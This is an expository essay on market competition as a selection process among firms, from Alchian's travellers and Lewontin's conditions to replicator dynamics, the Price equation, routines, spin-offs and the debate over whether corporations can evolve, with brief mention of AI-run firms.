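# Market competition as a selection process acting on firms, human-run and AI-run

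## What it means for a market to select firms

Market selection is the change in a population of firms that happens because some firms last longer, grow faster or are imitated more than others. A town with twenty bakeries will have a different mix of bakeries ten years later. Part of the difference will come from bakers changing how they work, and part from closures, expansions and copying, which can change the mix even if hardly any baker sets out to change anything. Evolutionary economists, who study industries as populations of differing firms, treat closures, expansions and copying as a distinct process, somewhat like natural selection in biology.

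Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, trace attempts to apply Darwin's principles outside biology back to Walter Bagehot in 1872 and Thorstein Veblen in 1899, and they credit Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) with applying them to firms. If profit and loss select among firms regardless of what managers intend, the ways of working that survive can look designed even though nobody designed them. This reasoning doesn't depend on who manages the firm, so it should apply in some form to an AI-run firm, meaning one in which AI systems make the management decisions, whoever legally owns it.

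### Alchian's travellers

Evolutionary economists usually start from *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), a short article by the American economist Armen Alchian. In the 1940s, economists disagreed about whether businessmen set prices and hired workers by textbook calculations. Alchian took neither side. He argued that under uncertainty no one can follow the instruction to "maximize profit", because each possible action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. One plan may have both a higher average profit and a greater risk of ruin than another. No fact available beforehand settles which of the two "maximizes" profit, though anyone can see afterwards which firm made money.

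So he built the theory on what happens afterwards. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations, soon the only people still moving will be on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing anything about the travellers' reasons. The survivors were lucky, though onlookers might call them shrewd. If the petrol is then moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed course.

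Firms survive if their realized profits are positive and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners wanted or believed. A firm earns a positive profit by doing better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. This is a weaker test than maximum profit. Alchian was cautious about inferring that surviving firms maximize profit, although Milton Friedman and others later used the selection argument to defend models in which they do.

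His example of a wage rise shows that the prediction is about the population of firms and need not hold for any single firm. Suppose wages go up and every employer truthfully answers a survey that he will not adjust his workforce. Firms that already use little labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals. More of them survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour than before, although no employer adjusted anything.

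Survival is poor evidence of skill, however. Alchian borrowed a game from the French mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. The chance that a pair has never drawn level is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so a game a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many pairs. Alchian concluded that a firm's surviving a hundred years proves nothing unless we know how many firms started and how large and frequent their gambles were.

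### Adoption and adaptation

The travellers illustrate what Alchian called adoption, in which the environment keeps some units and eliminates others without the units themselves changing. In adaptation, a firm changes its own behaviour in response to what its managers see. Alchian first left adaptation out to show how much adoption could do alone, then added it back because he did not think real managers acted blindly.

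He expected firms to adapt mostly by imitation. Managers who cannot calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or the habit of following a rival's price. Following custom also protects managers from blame, because one who departs from it and fails has no excuse. Imitation produces novelty too, since a firm that copies badly may stumble on something better, which others then copy.

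Alchian had less faith in trial and error. It leads a firm to the best available policy only if managers can tell a successful trial from a failed one and each step improves on the last. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions change during the search, managers cannot compare one trial with the next, and the only result of a trial is that the firm survives or fails.

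Adoption and adaptation can be hard to tell apart from outside. If most firms in an industry share a practice, firms that lacked it may have closed (adoption) or copied it (adaptation), and a snapshot of the industry is not enough to tell which. Adoption requires firms with worse practices to shrink or fail. Adaptation can happen without any failures, but then the result depends on what managers notice and want.

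Alchian ended by naming imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation therefore has two roles in his scheme, because the copying firm adapts and the copied practice is passed on. The economist Edith Penrose objected to this use of biology, and he replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, largely supports him. It traces the reasoning to the statistics Alchian had learned as a student and to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the regular behaviour of a gas from the irregular motion of its molecules. On this reading, the argument requires a population with unequal chances of survival, but not genes. That seems right to me for one round of sorting. Whether the effects of many rounds accumulate is a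 separate question, which biologists have treated more exactly.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He held that a population evolves by natural selection as long as its members differ from one another (variation), members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

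Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he named culture as one that would work. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will change in proportion if one divides faster. Selection among firms can likewise continue in a boom, when hardly any fail, as long as some kinds of firm expand faster than others. But Lewontin also said that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence for it. His conditions show that a population of firms could evolve in this way, but finding out whether one does requires measurement.

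Selection requires variation, and firms easily meet this condition because they differ in costs, products, prices and hiring habits. But closures reduce that variation. Suppose travellers are spread over several roads and only one has petrol. If everyone on the other roads vanished for good, moving the petrol would leave the new road empty. Hodgson and Knudsen use the term subset selection for sorting that only keeps some members of an existing set, like choosing apples from a stall. In *The nature and units of social selection* (2006), they point out that it cannot account for new variation. An industry needs founders, innovators or careless imitators to supply that.

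For firms, differential success means profit and loss, and the growth, credit and closures that follow. Profit and loss go to the firm as a whole, and people inside it generally receive rewards only through its accounts and incentive schemes, according to *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024). This is a reason to treat the firm, not the employee, as the unit that the market sorts. For the market to select firms, their unequal success must also result from differences between them, since chance alone can produce very unequal results, as it does among Borel's equally skilled coin-tossers.

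Heredity is the hardest condition to apply to firms, since most have nothing like offspring. Instead, a firm can stay similar from year to year, or other firms can adopt its routines, the regular ways in which an organization does things such as setting prices. Without some such resemblance, the effects of sorting don't accumulate. If Borel's surviving players started a new game with their scores reset, they would last no longer than anyone else. Likewise, if cost advantages went to different firms at random each year, firms would keep closing but the closures would never lower the industry's costs. Hodgson and Knudsen think routines do pass between organizations, but imperfectly, and they leave it as an empirical question whether copying in economic life is faithful enough for the Darwinian account to hold.

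### Three ways for a firm to be fit

In biology, fitness is roughly long-run reproductive output in a given environment. For a firm, the nearest equivalent is its expected contribution to the later population, which it can make by surviving, by growing, or by having others copy it. Because fitness is an expected value, a firm can outlast equally fit rivals by luck, just as one pair of Borel's equally fit players is still tossing after a thousand years.

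An invented industry of 100 equal firms, ten of which use a new kind of oven, shows how the routes differ:

- *Survival.* Thirty of the other ninety firms close and nothing else changes. Firms with the new oven go from 10 per cent of all firms to 14 per cent (10 of 70).
- *Growth.* Nobody closes, but the ten double their output. Their share of output goes from 10 to 18 per cent (20 of 110).
- *Copying.* Nobody closes or grows, but fifteen rivals install the same oven, and 25 per cent of firms now have it.

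When other firms copy the ten pioneers, the pioneers gain nothing and probably lose an advantage. The later population contains more firms like them, which is what counts under the definition, but their owners would have preferred to keep the oven secret. One route can also work against another. Heavy borrowing, for example, speeds growth but makes bankruptcy more likely. A claim that the market selects for a trait is therefore incomplete unless the route is specified. In a simulation in Knudsen's *The role of selection processes* (2019), the productivity of a population of organizations developed differently depending on whether selection worked by survival or through successors.

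Profit also differs from fitness. A family restaurant may earn excellent profits for fifty years, spend them all on the family, and never open a second branch or be copied by other firms.

### External selection regimes and ecological scaffolding

An external selection regime is the set of conditions outside a unit that determine which units persist, whatever they aim at. For the travellers it was the location of the petrol. For a firm it includes the prices customers will pay, wages, interest rates, whether banks will renew its loans, tax and bankruptcy law, and its rivals, whose efficiency sets the standard it has to meet. Nobody needs to intend the result, since a loan officer who turns down a weak company is thinking about the loan, not the future make-up of the industry.

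Whether something is external depends on the unit. A board that shuts a loss-making division is outside the division but inside the firm. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hundred cells that form a ball. The cause may be internal, in how the cells develop, or external, if somebody packed them into a round container. Explaining thrifty firms by tight credit is an external explanation, like the container.

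Outside conditions may create units of selection as well as sort those that already exist. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, argue that an environment can impose on mere collections the boundaries and life cycles that let selection act on them as wholes. They call this ecological scaffolding, and their subject is the origin of many-celled life. Suppose food lies in separate patches and a single cell lands on each. The cell multiplies, the food runs out and numbers fall. At regular intervals, wind or tide carries some cells away to found new patches, one cell to a patch. Separate patches make the groups differ as groups. A patch with many live cells at dispersal founds many daughter patches, and founding by one cell makes the daughters resemble the parent. Without the patches and dispersal, the groups immediately stop being units.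 In simulations reported in the paper's 2019 preprint, the timing of dispersal strongly affected which growth rate spread. With the starting growth rate, numbers in a patch peaked at about time 16.5. When dispersal came at time 10, while cells were still multiplying, faster growth spread. When it came at time 30, slower growth spread because patches of slow growers had more living cells left to send out, even though fast growers still outcompeted slow growers within any one patch.

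Black and colleagues built this model for cells, so each part of the analogy with markets needs checking. The patch corresponds to the separate property, accounts and debts, mostly established by company law, that keep one firm's gains and losses apart from another's. Food corresponds to cash and credit. Dispersal corresponds to an existing firm giving rise to a new one, as when it spins off a division, when staff leave to set up on their own, or when an investor pays for a copy of a business that has worked. These events and insolvency give firms births and deaths over years. Meanwhile, people and departments inside each firm compete for budgets and promotion over months, and a department that grows at the firm's expense corresponds to the fast-growing cell.

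The analogy is weakest where the model makes two strict assumptions. First, cells in the model never move between established patches, whereas employees often change employers and take their habits with them. Second, a single cell founds each patch, which makes inheritance very faithful, while a new firm usually draws people, money and ideas from several older firms and closely resembles none of them. Black and colleagues say that scaffolding survives larger founding groups and uneven timing "up to a point", but a model of cells can't be used to locate that point for companies.

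Bourrat and colleagues use the word endogenization for the stage at which a collective has evolved properties that hold it together without an outside scaffold, as when cells begin to make the material that binds them. A company that would fall apart if courts stopped enforcing its contracts has not reached that stage, although it might still be a good unit of selection while courts enforce them.

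The first question is which of these conditions real firms meet and how well, that is, whether their advantages last and whether firms without those advantages shrink or close. The second is whether AI-run firms would meet the conditions better, since a company can copy software exactly, which it has never been able to do with its staff.

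## How differences in profit change an industry

An industry's average cost can fall without any firm becoming more efficient, as long as low-cost firms grow faster than high-cost ones. Profit can make this happen because it pays for new machines and premises. Nelson and Winter built this link between profit and growth into the computer models in their 1982 book.

### Growth out of profit

In Nelson and Winter's model, firms make the same product and sell all they can produce at whatever price clears the market. Each firm follows a routine for research spending, which gives it some chance of finding a cheaper method or copying a rival's. It then expands according to the profit it has made, without working out the best possible investment.

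In *Evolutionary Price Theory*, Bloch (2025) traces the effects of a single innovation on such an industry. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose every mill has a full cost of £10 a unit, with £8.50 going on running costs such as wages and materials, and £1.50 on research and replacing worn-out machines. The price is also £10, so the mills cover their costs and none expands. Then one mill finds a method that cuts its full cost to £8.

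1. At first the price stays at £10, because the industry's output has not changed. The innovating mill earns a net profit of £2 a unit.
2. It spends that profit on new capacity, and the extra output pushes the price down to, say, £9.60. The innovator still earns £1.60 a unit and continues to grow. The other mills can no longer pay for all their replacement machines, so they stop investing, but they stay open because each unit brings in more than its running costs.
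3. The price keeps falling as the innovator expands. Once it drops below £8.50, the other mills lose money on every unit and close.
4. The innovator's own growth slows as the price approaches £8, where its profit disappears.

In this model, a firm's growth rate is its profit as a fraction of cost, times the share of profit it reinvests, divided by the capital it needs for each pound of annual cost. At a price of £10, the innovator's profit is 25 per cent of its cost. If it reinvests all of it and needs £2 of capital for each pound of annual cost, it grows by 12.5 per cent a year. If its owners take half the profit, it grows by 6.25 per cent.

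Here the innovator gains share only by building capacity, since everyone sells at the same price. Where products differ and firms set their own prices, a low-cost firm can also win customers by charging less, but this leaves it less money for expansion. In the economist Stanley Metcalfe's 1998 model, which Bloch sets out, each firm balances the two by choosing the price at which demand for its product grows at the same rate as its capacity.

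### The share equation

Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, had already described competing firms with replicator dynamics, which evolutionary biologists use to follow the shares of different types in a population. Each type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If the advantage is a lower unit cost, the replicator equation for a firm is:

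new share = share + φ × share × (average cost − own cost)

The average weights each firm by its market share, and φ (phi) measures how much growth a given cost advantage produces in one period.

In the 1998 model, φ depends on how much firms reinvest and how readily customers switch. Suppose a profit of £1 a unit pays for 20 per cent more capacity a year, and a price £1 below the average raises a firm's sales by 20 per cent a year. For its sales and capacity to grow at the same rate, a firm whose unit costs are £1 below average has to charge 50p less than average and keep the other 50p as extra profit. Both then grow 10 percentage points a year faster than the industry's, so φ is 0.1. In general, if *f* is the growth that £1 of unit profit pays for and β (beta) is the growth that a £1 price advantage attracts, φ = *f*β/(*f* + β). This is always smaller than both *f* and β, so selection is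 slow whenever firms reinvest little or customers rarely switch.

Now take three firms with those values, in a market whose total sales are constant:

| Firm | Unit cost | Price | Profit per unit | Growth | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £9.65 | −£0.35 | −7% | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| B | £9 | £9.15 | £0.15 | +3% | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| C | £8 | £8.65 | £0.65 | +13% | 0.200 | 0.226 |

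The industry's average cost starts at £9.30 (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8). After one round it is £9.239, although each firm's costs have not changed. The average can fall even while Firm A grows. If the whole market grew by 10 per cent a year, A would expand by about 3 per cent and still lose share.

Under the equation alone, no firm ever closes, because A loses only a fraction of its share each round. After ten rounds, A still has 18 per cent of the market, C has 52 per cent, and average cost is £8.65. If A had instead run out of money in the first round, and B and C had taken over its customers in proportion to their size, average cost would have dropped to £8.60 at once. How quickly average cost falls therefore depends a good deal on how long a loss-making firm can stay open.

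### Fisher's principle

The fall of 0.061 in the first round equals φ times the variance of cost, which measures how widely the firms' costs are spread. The variance is the sum of each firm's squared distance from the average cost, weighted by its share: 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 1.3² = 0.61. The distance is squared because a firm further from the average gains or loses share faster, and each point of share it gains or loses also moves the average more.

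The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher proved a similar result for natural selection in 1930, that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. *The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) reports that Nelson and Winter noted the resemblance to their own analysis in a footnote. Metcalfe named the general version "Fisher's Principle". It holds that when selection acts on a varied population in a constant environment, how fast average behaviour changes depends on how much the members differ.

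The three-firm result is strictly a case of a companion theorem that applies to any trait, since cost is a trait and not fitness itself. The average of a trait changes by its covariance with fitness, which measures the extent to which firms with more of the trait also grow faster. In the example, this covariance is −0.061, since firms with higher costs grow more slowly. It reduces to φ times the variance because only cost affects growth.

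Bloch describes the variance as declining over time. In the example it eventually does, but first it rises from 0.61 to about 0.67 over four rounds, because the lowest-cost firm starts out small and the spread widens as it catches up with A. Average cost therefore falls fastest in the middle of the process. Metcalfe's account allows for this, because the rate of change of each population statistic, such as the average or the variance, depends on higher-order ones, such as the lopsidedness of the distribution.

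Firm B shows that fitness is relative. It gains share for five rounds, peaking at about 33 per cent. By then average cost has fallen below £9, and from the sixth round B loses share even though its costs and methods have not changed.

### The Price equation

Real firms do not keep their costs fixed while the market sorts them. The American scientist George Price found a way, published in 1970, to separate the effect of sorting from the effect of changes in the things sorted. In the notation of Andersen and Holm, who apply it to firms, the equation is:

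Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω Δz)

Here z is the trait of interest, say a firm's unit cost, and Δz̄ is the change in the industry's average cost between two dates. The symbol ω (omega) is a firm's relative fitness, its later share divided by its earlier share. For firms A, B and C, ω is 0.93, 1.03 and 1.13.

The first term on the right, the selection effect, is how much average cost would have changed if every firm had kept its old cost and only the shares had changed. In the example, this is the −0.061 found above.

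The second term is the transmission effect, which Andersen and Holm call the intra-member effect. It measures how much firms' own costs changed between the two dates, weighting each firm by its later share. The term falls when a firm learns to waste less and rises when one becomes careless. Suppose C's costs rise from £8 to £8.20 because it has expanded too quickly to train its staff. Transmission adds 0.226 × 0.20, or about 0.045, so average cost falls by only 0.016 in total. If each firm instead finds a saving of 10p, average cost falls by 0.161, and most of the improvement comes from learning.

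In biology, the transmission term is usually many times smaller than the selection term, but Andersen and Holm report that selection often accounts for only a relatively small share of the change in productivity data on firms. They suggest that the two terms are not fully independent, because managers change their methods partly in response to competition. If B's managers cut costs because they saw A lose customers, the saving counts as transmission even though competition led to it.

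The equation requires each firm at the later date to have a counterpart at the earlier one. Spin-offs can count as part of the parent, and a merged firm can be divided between its predecessors in proportion to their sizes. New firms have no earlier counterpart, so Andersen and Holm add separate terms for entry and, for symmetry, exit. An analyst can apply the same split inside each firm, to its departments or employees.

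The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any two censuses of an industry, whatever happened in between. It reliably accounts for the change between them, but a selection term of −0.061 doesn't prove that low cost made firms grow. C might have had low costs but grown because it had the best location.

### Where the mechanism breaks down

Without new variation, selection eventually stops lowering average cost because the remaining firms all have the same costs. Once C has the whole market, average cost stays at £8 even if a £6 method exists, unless a firm discovers that method through the kind of research Nelson and Winter's firms pay for. Imitation can also remove the differences between firms before selection has had much effect. If A and B copied C's method in the first year, average cost would fall to £8 immediately, and the whole fall would count as transmission in the Price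 equation.

The mechanism also fails if a cost advantage does not lead to growth. Suppose C's owners take out all the profit, like the family restaurant in the earlier example, while the market expands by 5 per cent a year. C remains the cheapest producer, but its share drops from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent in ten years. Bloch reports Metcalfe's finding that average cost falls fastest if the low-cost firms also reinvest the most. Banks strengthen the link between profit and growth by lending more readily to profitable firms. The Austrian economist Josef Steindl thought this link would weaken as an industry matured. Once the high-cost firms had nearly gone, the survivors would see a common interest in competing less aggressively, and would use their profits to repay debt or reward shareholders and managers. Subsidies can also break the link by letting a firm that loses money keep its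 capacity.

Growth can remove a firm's cost advantage. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) argue in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* that a firm that needs to hire quickly may have to offer higher wages than its rivals, which raises its unit costs. Firms compete for workers and capital as well as customers, and a trait that helps in one of these markets may hurt in another. Holm and colleagues conclude that when profit and investment are only loosely connected, the firm with the lowest costs need not be the fittest.

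Suppliers are a further complication, because their growth depends on their customers'. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, modelled producers of final goods that each buy from a particular supplier and can't easily switch, since the two have adapted their production to each other. If an efficient car maker buys from a wasteful parts maker, and a failing car maker buys from a better one, the wasteful parts maker grows while the better one shrinks. When Cantner and colleagues allowed firms to change partners, selection began to favour the more efficient suppliers again. They offer this reversal as one reason why the simple replicator model has found little empirical support. It is a theoretical possibility, since their results come from algebra and simulation and assume that suppliers' output follows their customers'.

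Luck can also outweigh the differences between firms. C's lower costs add 10 percentage points a year to its growth relative to B's. Suppose accidents, fashions and lost contracts also move each firm's yearly growth up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 30 points. C will then outgrow B in only about three years out of five. Even over ten years, B has nearly a one in four chance of growing more than C. In an industry with thousands of firms, this luck mostly averages out as long as it is unrelated to cost, and average cost falls roughly as the equation predicts. With three firms, luck doesn't average out, and the industry may end up with the worse method.

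When several traits matter at once, chance may obscure which ones the market favours, even among a hundred firms. Holm and colleagues simulated populations of 100 business units, each with three independently drawn traits. In rare cases, chance associations between the traits raised the average of one trait even though, other things being equal, units with more of it grew more slowly. An observer who saw only the rising average would wrongly conclude that the market favoured the trait.

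Finally, Fisher's Principle assumes a constant environment, and shares take time to move. Suppose that C's share rises from 20 to 35 per cent over the first five rounds of the three-firm example, and then a change in fuel prices reverses the costs, so that A produces at £8 and C at £10. After five more rounds, A, B and C have 50, 31 and 19 per cent of the market, almost exactly where they started. Anyone who compared only the first year with the last would miss that the lowest-cost firm gained share in every round.

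## How firms pass on their ways of working

In the three-firm example, a firm with low costs in one round still had low costs in the next. For that to happen in a real industry, something inside the firm has to carry the advantage forward. Nelson and Winter proposed that routines do this, and compared them to genes.

### Routines and the firms that carry them

Hodgson and Knudsen treat a routine as a capacity of a group, as distinct from the behaviour it produces. A firm that closes for the weekend keeps its routines, because the staff can resume them on Monday. The capacity depends on employees' habits, which fit together so that one person's action prompts the next person's. In a bakery, the packer might start when she sees trays cooling on the rack, and the driver might leave when the van is full. If the packer resigns, her replacement learns the job from the same cues and from colleagues,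 so a routine can outlast everyone who first took part in it.

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that routines are replicators and firms are interactors, a distinction they take from the philosopher David Hull. Replicators, such as genes, pass on their structure through copies. Interactors, such as organisms, interact with their environment as wholes, and their success or failure determines what happens to the replicators they carry. For example, customers and banks deal with a bakery as a whole, not with its delivery routine. If bad pricing bankrupts the bakery, an excellent delivery routine disappears with it, unless another firm has adopted it.

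A bakery already in business can copy its pricing from one rival and its delivery rounds from another, whereas an animal keeps the genes it got at conception. A routine can therefore spread even while the firm that invented it shrinks, so knowing which firms the market favours is not enough to predict which routines will become common.

Hodgson and Knudsen test whether routines count as replicators using four criteria from Robert Aunger, who studies cultural transmission. The source has to help cause the copy, the copy has to resemble the source, the information behind the resemblance has to come from the source, and one thing has to become two. They conclude that routines meet all four criteria but are "much inferior to genes" in how long they last and how accurately they are copied. How much of a routine is lost in copying depends a good deal on how it is passed on.

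### Persistence inside one firm

The simplest case is a firm that stays in business and keeps working as before. By Aunger's criteria this is not replication, because one thing does not become two, but it gives market selection something stable to act on. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who study populations of organizations, strongly emphasize this kind of inertia. Hodgson and Knudsen report that Hannan and Freeman's 1989 book describes selection as centered on deeply embedded, durable rules and treats the inheritance of acquired changes as unimportant.

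Some routines last longer than others. A company that depends on new products may keep changing how it develops them, while managing stock or setting prices the same way for years. Market shares move slowly, so selection has more effect on how the company manages stock than on anything it revises every season.

Whether a firm's routines persist also depends on how well new staff learn them from colleagues, a process outsiders don't see. If a fifth of the staff leave at random each year and are replaced, only about a third of the original staff remain after five years, and everyone else has learned the routines from colleagues. A firm that trains people badly can therefore lose its advantage without any manager deciding to change anything.

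### Imitation by rivals

A rival can see a firm's prices, products and opening hours, but not the habits behind them. To imitate the firm, it has to build its own habits that produce similar behaviour, and it may copy incidental features while missing the one that matters. For example, a bakery may sell cheap bread because its bakers prepare the dough the evening before. A competitor that copies the price and the paper bags but not the evening preparation will probably lose money.

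Hodgson and Knudsen think that organizations find imitation harder than individuals do. People have had millions of years to evolve a sense of which of another person's actions matter, whereas complex organizations are very recent. Successful transfers of routines typically combine written instructions with personal example, advice and contact, and the receiving firm has to be flexible enough to fit the routine into its own culture. People often carry routines between firms, as when employees change jobs or consultants take to one client what they learned at another.

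Sometimes a practice spreads without selection because a third party imposes it. If a government requires every firm to keep its accounts in a certain way, thousands of firms may soon share that routine, whether or not the firms that had it first were doing well.

### Spin-offs

A firm's closest equivalent to a child is a new company founded by its former employees. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, the economist Steven Klepper (2009) traced the backgrounds of the 714 American carmakers that entered the industry from 1895 to 1925. He counted 142 as spin-offs, meaning that a founder had previously worked for another carmaker. Another 224 had roots in other businesses, most often carriages, bicycles or engines, and the remaining 348 were start-ups with neither background.

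Spin-offs lasted longer than start-ups. They did best in Detroit, but even elsewhere their risk of leaving the industry in a given year was 34 per cent lower than that of start-ups. If 15 per cent of start-ups left each year, about 20 of every 100 would remain after ten years, against 35 of every 100 spin-offs. The nine spin-offs that came from leading carmakers and also began at the largest sizes had a yearly risk 87 per cent lower than that of comparable entrants. Nine firms is a small sample, though, and the estimate can't separate the effect of what the founders had learned from that of the money they started with.

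*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) found that firms that produced cars for longer had longer-lived spin-offs, both in Detroit and elsewhere. Four early Detroit firms, Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick (which became part of General Motors), had 22 spin-offs in total, and those had 19 further descendants. Ten of the twelve later Detroit-area entrants that became leading producers belonged to this family. Leading carmakers also had spin-offs at a higher rate than others, so success affected the number of spin-offs as well as their quality. Spin-offs were similarly concentrated in semiconductors, where Fairchild was the parent of 24 of the 91 that Klepper counted.

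The inheritance was far from exact. In Klepper's model, only a highly competent parent can have a highly competent spin-off, but many of its spin-offs will still be mediocre. He assumed this because studies of several industries pointed that way. Spin-offs may also differ from their parents on purpose. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007) explains spin-offs by disagreements that lead employees to leave and start their own firms. A founder who leaves over a rejected design takes much of the old firm's know-how along but does at least one thing differently.

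Survival records don't show what founders took with them from their former employers. Able engineers may have sought out the best carmakers and would perhaps have done well without working there. In *Scaling Production*, Sandeep Pillai of Bocconi University objects that Klepper's analysis leaves out how many cars each firm made, and that some of the key firms may not have been spin-offs. Pillai thinks Detroit led the industry by 1903 because several firms there had worked out by experiment how to manufacture cars. This dispute is more about Detroit than about inheritance, but the results for the most successful spin-offs rest on so few firms that reclassifying two or three could change them noticeably.

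### Deliberate copying of outlets

Restaurant chains and many retailers deliberately copy their own outlets. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as strategy*, define replication as creating and running a large number of similar outlets, and they report that companies do this in over 60 industries. They argue that such a company does more than repeat a simple formula, because it must explore to work out and refine a business model before it can settle the model and copy it on a large scale.

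A company copies its ways of working from a template. Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, explains that the template approximates what Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, the full and correct specification of which features are worth copying and where they will work. Nobody knows the Arrow core in advance, so the company has to learn it from experience. For example, a coffee chain might credit its beans for success that came from its corner sites.

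Winter, Szulanski and colleagues argue in *Reproducing Knowledge* that a template can work better if new outlets copy it precisely, though companies commonly believe they should adapt each outlet to its surroundings. One reason is that managers may not know the Arrow core, meaning which features of the template matter, and so may drop an important one while trying to improve things. Exact copying may still be wrong for a completely new setting, but redesign is risky too, and the one attempt that Gupta, Hoopes and Knott studied in *Redesigning routines for replication* failed.

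In *Replication using templates*, Lawrence (2025) used data from a large American retail chain and found that stores learn a new practice both from templates and from their own experience with it. When the stores or their circumstances were similar, choosing a few better-performing templates mattered more than choosing many.

A chain's head office can inspect an outlet, correct it and retrain the staff. Rivals and departing employees who copy a firm have no such oversight, so outlets are probably the most faithful copies that firms make. Most company-owned outlets enlarge an existing firm rather than start a new one, so in market competition this kind of copying is mainly a way to grow without losing an advantage. Firm C lacked a good template in the earlier example, where its costs rose when it expanded too quickly.

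### What imperfect copying costs

Heritability is the share of a firm's advantage that its successors or copies keep. Suppose the average firm in an industry scores 100 on some measure of efficiency, the firms selected for copying average 110, and the next generation consists entirely of their copies. The new average is 102 if the copies keep 20 per cent of the 10-point lead, and 109 if they keep 90 per cent. In the terms of the Price equation, the selection effect is 10 points in both cases, while the transmission effect is −8 points in the first and −1 point in the second.

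The difference grows over several generations, and its size depends on the level that copying errors pull firms back towards. Suppose that the best firms again lead the average by 10 points in every generation, and that copying errors pull firms back towards the original 100, perhaps because new staff arrive with the same ordinary habits. With 90 per cent heritability, the average rises from 109 to 117.1 and then 124.4, and keeps rising towards 190. With 20 per cent, it rises from 102 to 102.4 and then 102.48, and never passes 102.5. Selection is equally strong in both industries, but in the one with 20 per cent heritability, nearly all of its effect is to replace what copying loses.

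Poor copying does less damage if errors pull firms back only to the current average, which might happen if new staff come from rivals that have also improved. The industry with 20 per cent heritability then gains 2 points per generation and reaches 110 after five, compared with 145 for the industry with 90 per cent heritability. Both calculations assume a steady supply of new variation.

Klepper's figures on carmakers measure how long spin-offs lasted. They can't be used to calculate heritability because they don't measure how much of a parent firm's lead in cost or quality its spin-offs kept.

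### The objection from poor copying

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, grants that corporations compete, die and occasionally have children, but denies that this is enough to produce complex adaptations. His conditions for those are stricter than Lewontin's. Differences in traits and in reproduction must be substantial and stay correlated, inheritance must be highly accurate over long stretches, and births must be frequent. These conditions must hold through many rounds.

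DNA is copied accurately enough for selection to accumulate, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage can therefore stay intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread, after which a second gene that depends on it can arise. Much of a corporation's character, by contrast, comes from its senior officers. An owner might copy the software managing an AI-run firm, but nobody can copy a chief executive. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over at most four generations. Even with perfect copying, Yudkowsky says, corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution.

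He accepts that incompetent firms go bust, so the firms we see are likely to be more competent than average. Similarly, a star that burns for a long time is more likely to be visible now than one that exploded early. But later stars do not inherit whatever made it last, and astronomers do not expect stars to contain complex organs that keep them burning.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations have variation and selection, "but they don't have replication". If they did, he would expect today's firms to be the extremely efficient descendants of a single company from fifty years ago. Instead, a spin-off may have none of what made its parent good, and many companies lose their early efficiency as they age, which would make persistence unreliable too. Bankruptcy also gives very little information, because it shows only that a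 firm's millions of decisions, taken together, failed.

The car industry supports much of Branwen's argument. Only 96 carmakers had any spin-offs between 1899 and 1924, and 68 of those had just one. Four out of five entrants had no parent in the industry. Then just 15 new firms appeared from 1923 to 1966, so no line of descent ran more than a few generations. But descendants of four companies took most of the leading places among later Detroit entrants, which resembles the takeover that Branwen says we don't see. He also judges that the average corporation is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago, but he gives no measurement and excludes gains from new technology. The exclusion matters because firms often adopt a technology by learning routines for using it.

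Yudkowsky estimates that bankruptcy contributes a "handful" of bits, where one bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely alternatives. As a rough check, nine of the 714 carmakers that entered the industry were left in 1941. Even if merit alone decided which survived, that selection amounts to a little over six bits, enough to choose one of about 80 ready-made plans for a car company. Specifying an assembly line takes far more information, which engineers had to supply.

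### Selection without offspring

A market can still change an industry a great deal even if no firm has offspring. One reader made the general point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that a single step of selection can have dramatic results even if it builds nothing complex. If a firm has 1 per cent of an industry and its sales grow by 10 per cent a year while its rivals' total sales stay flat, it will have half the market in about 48 years. The firm's persistence takes the place of heredity, because the firm has to keep its advantage all that time.

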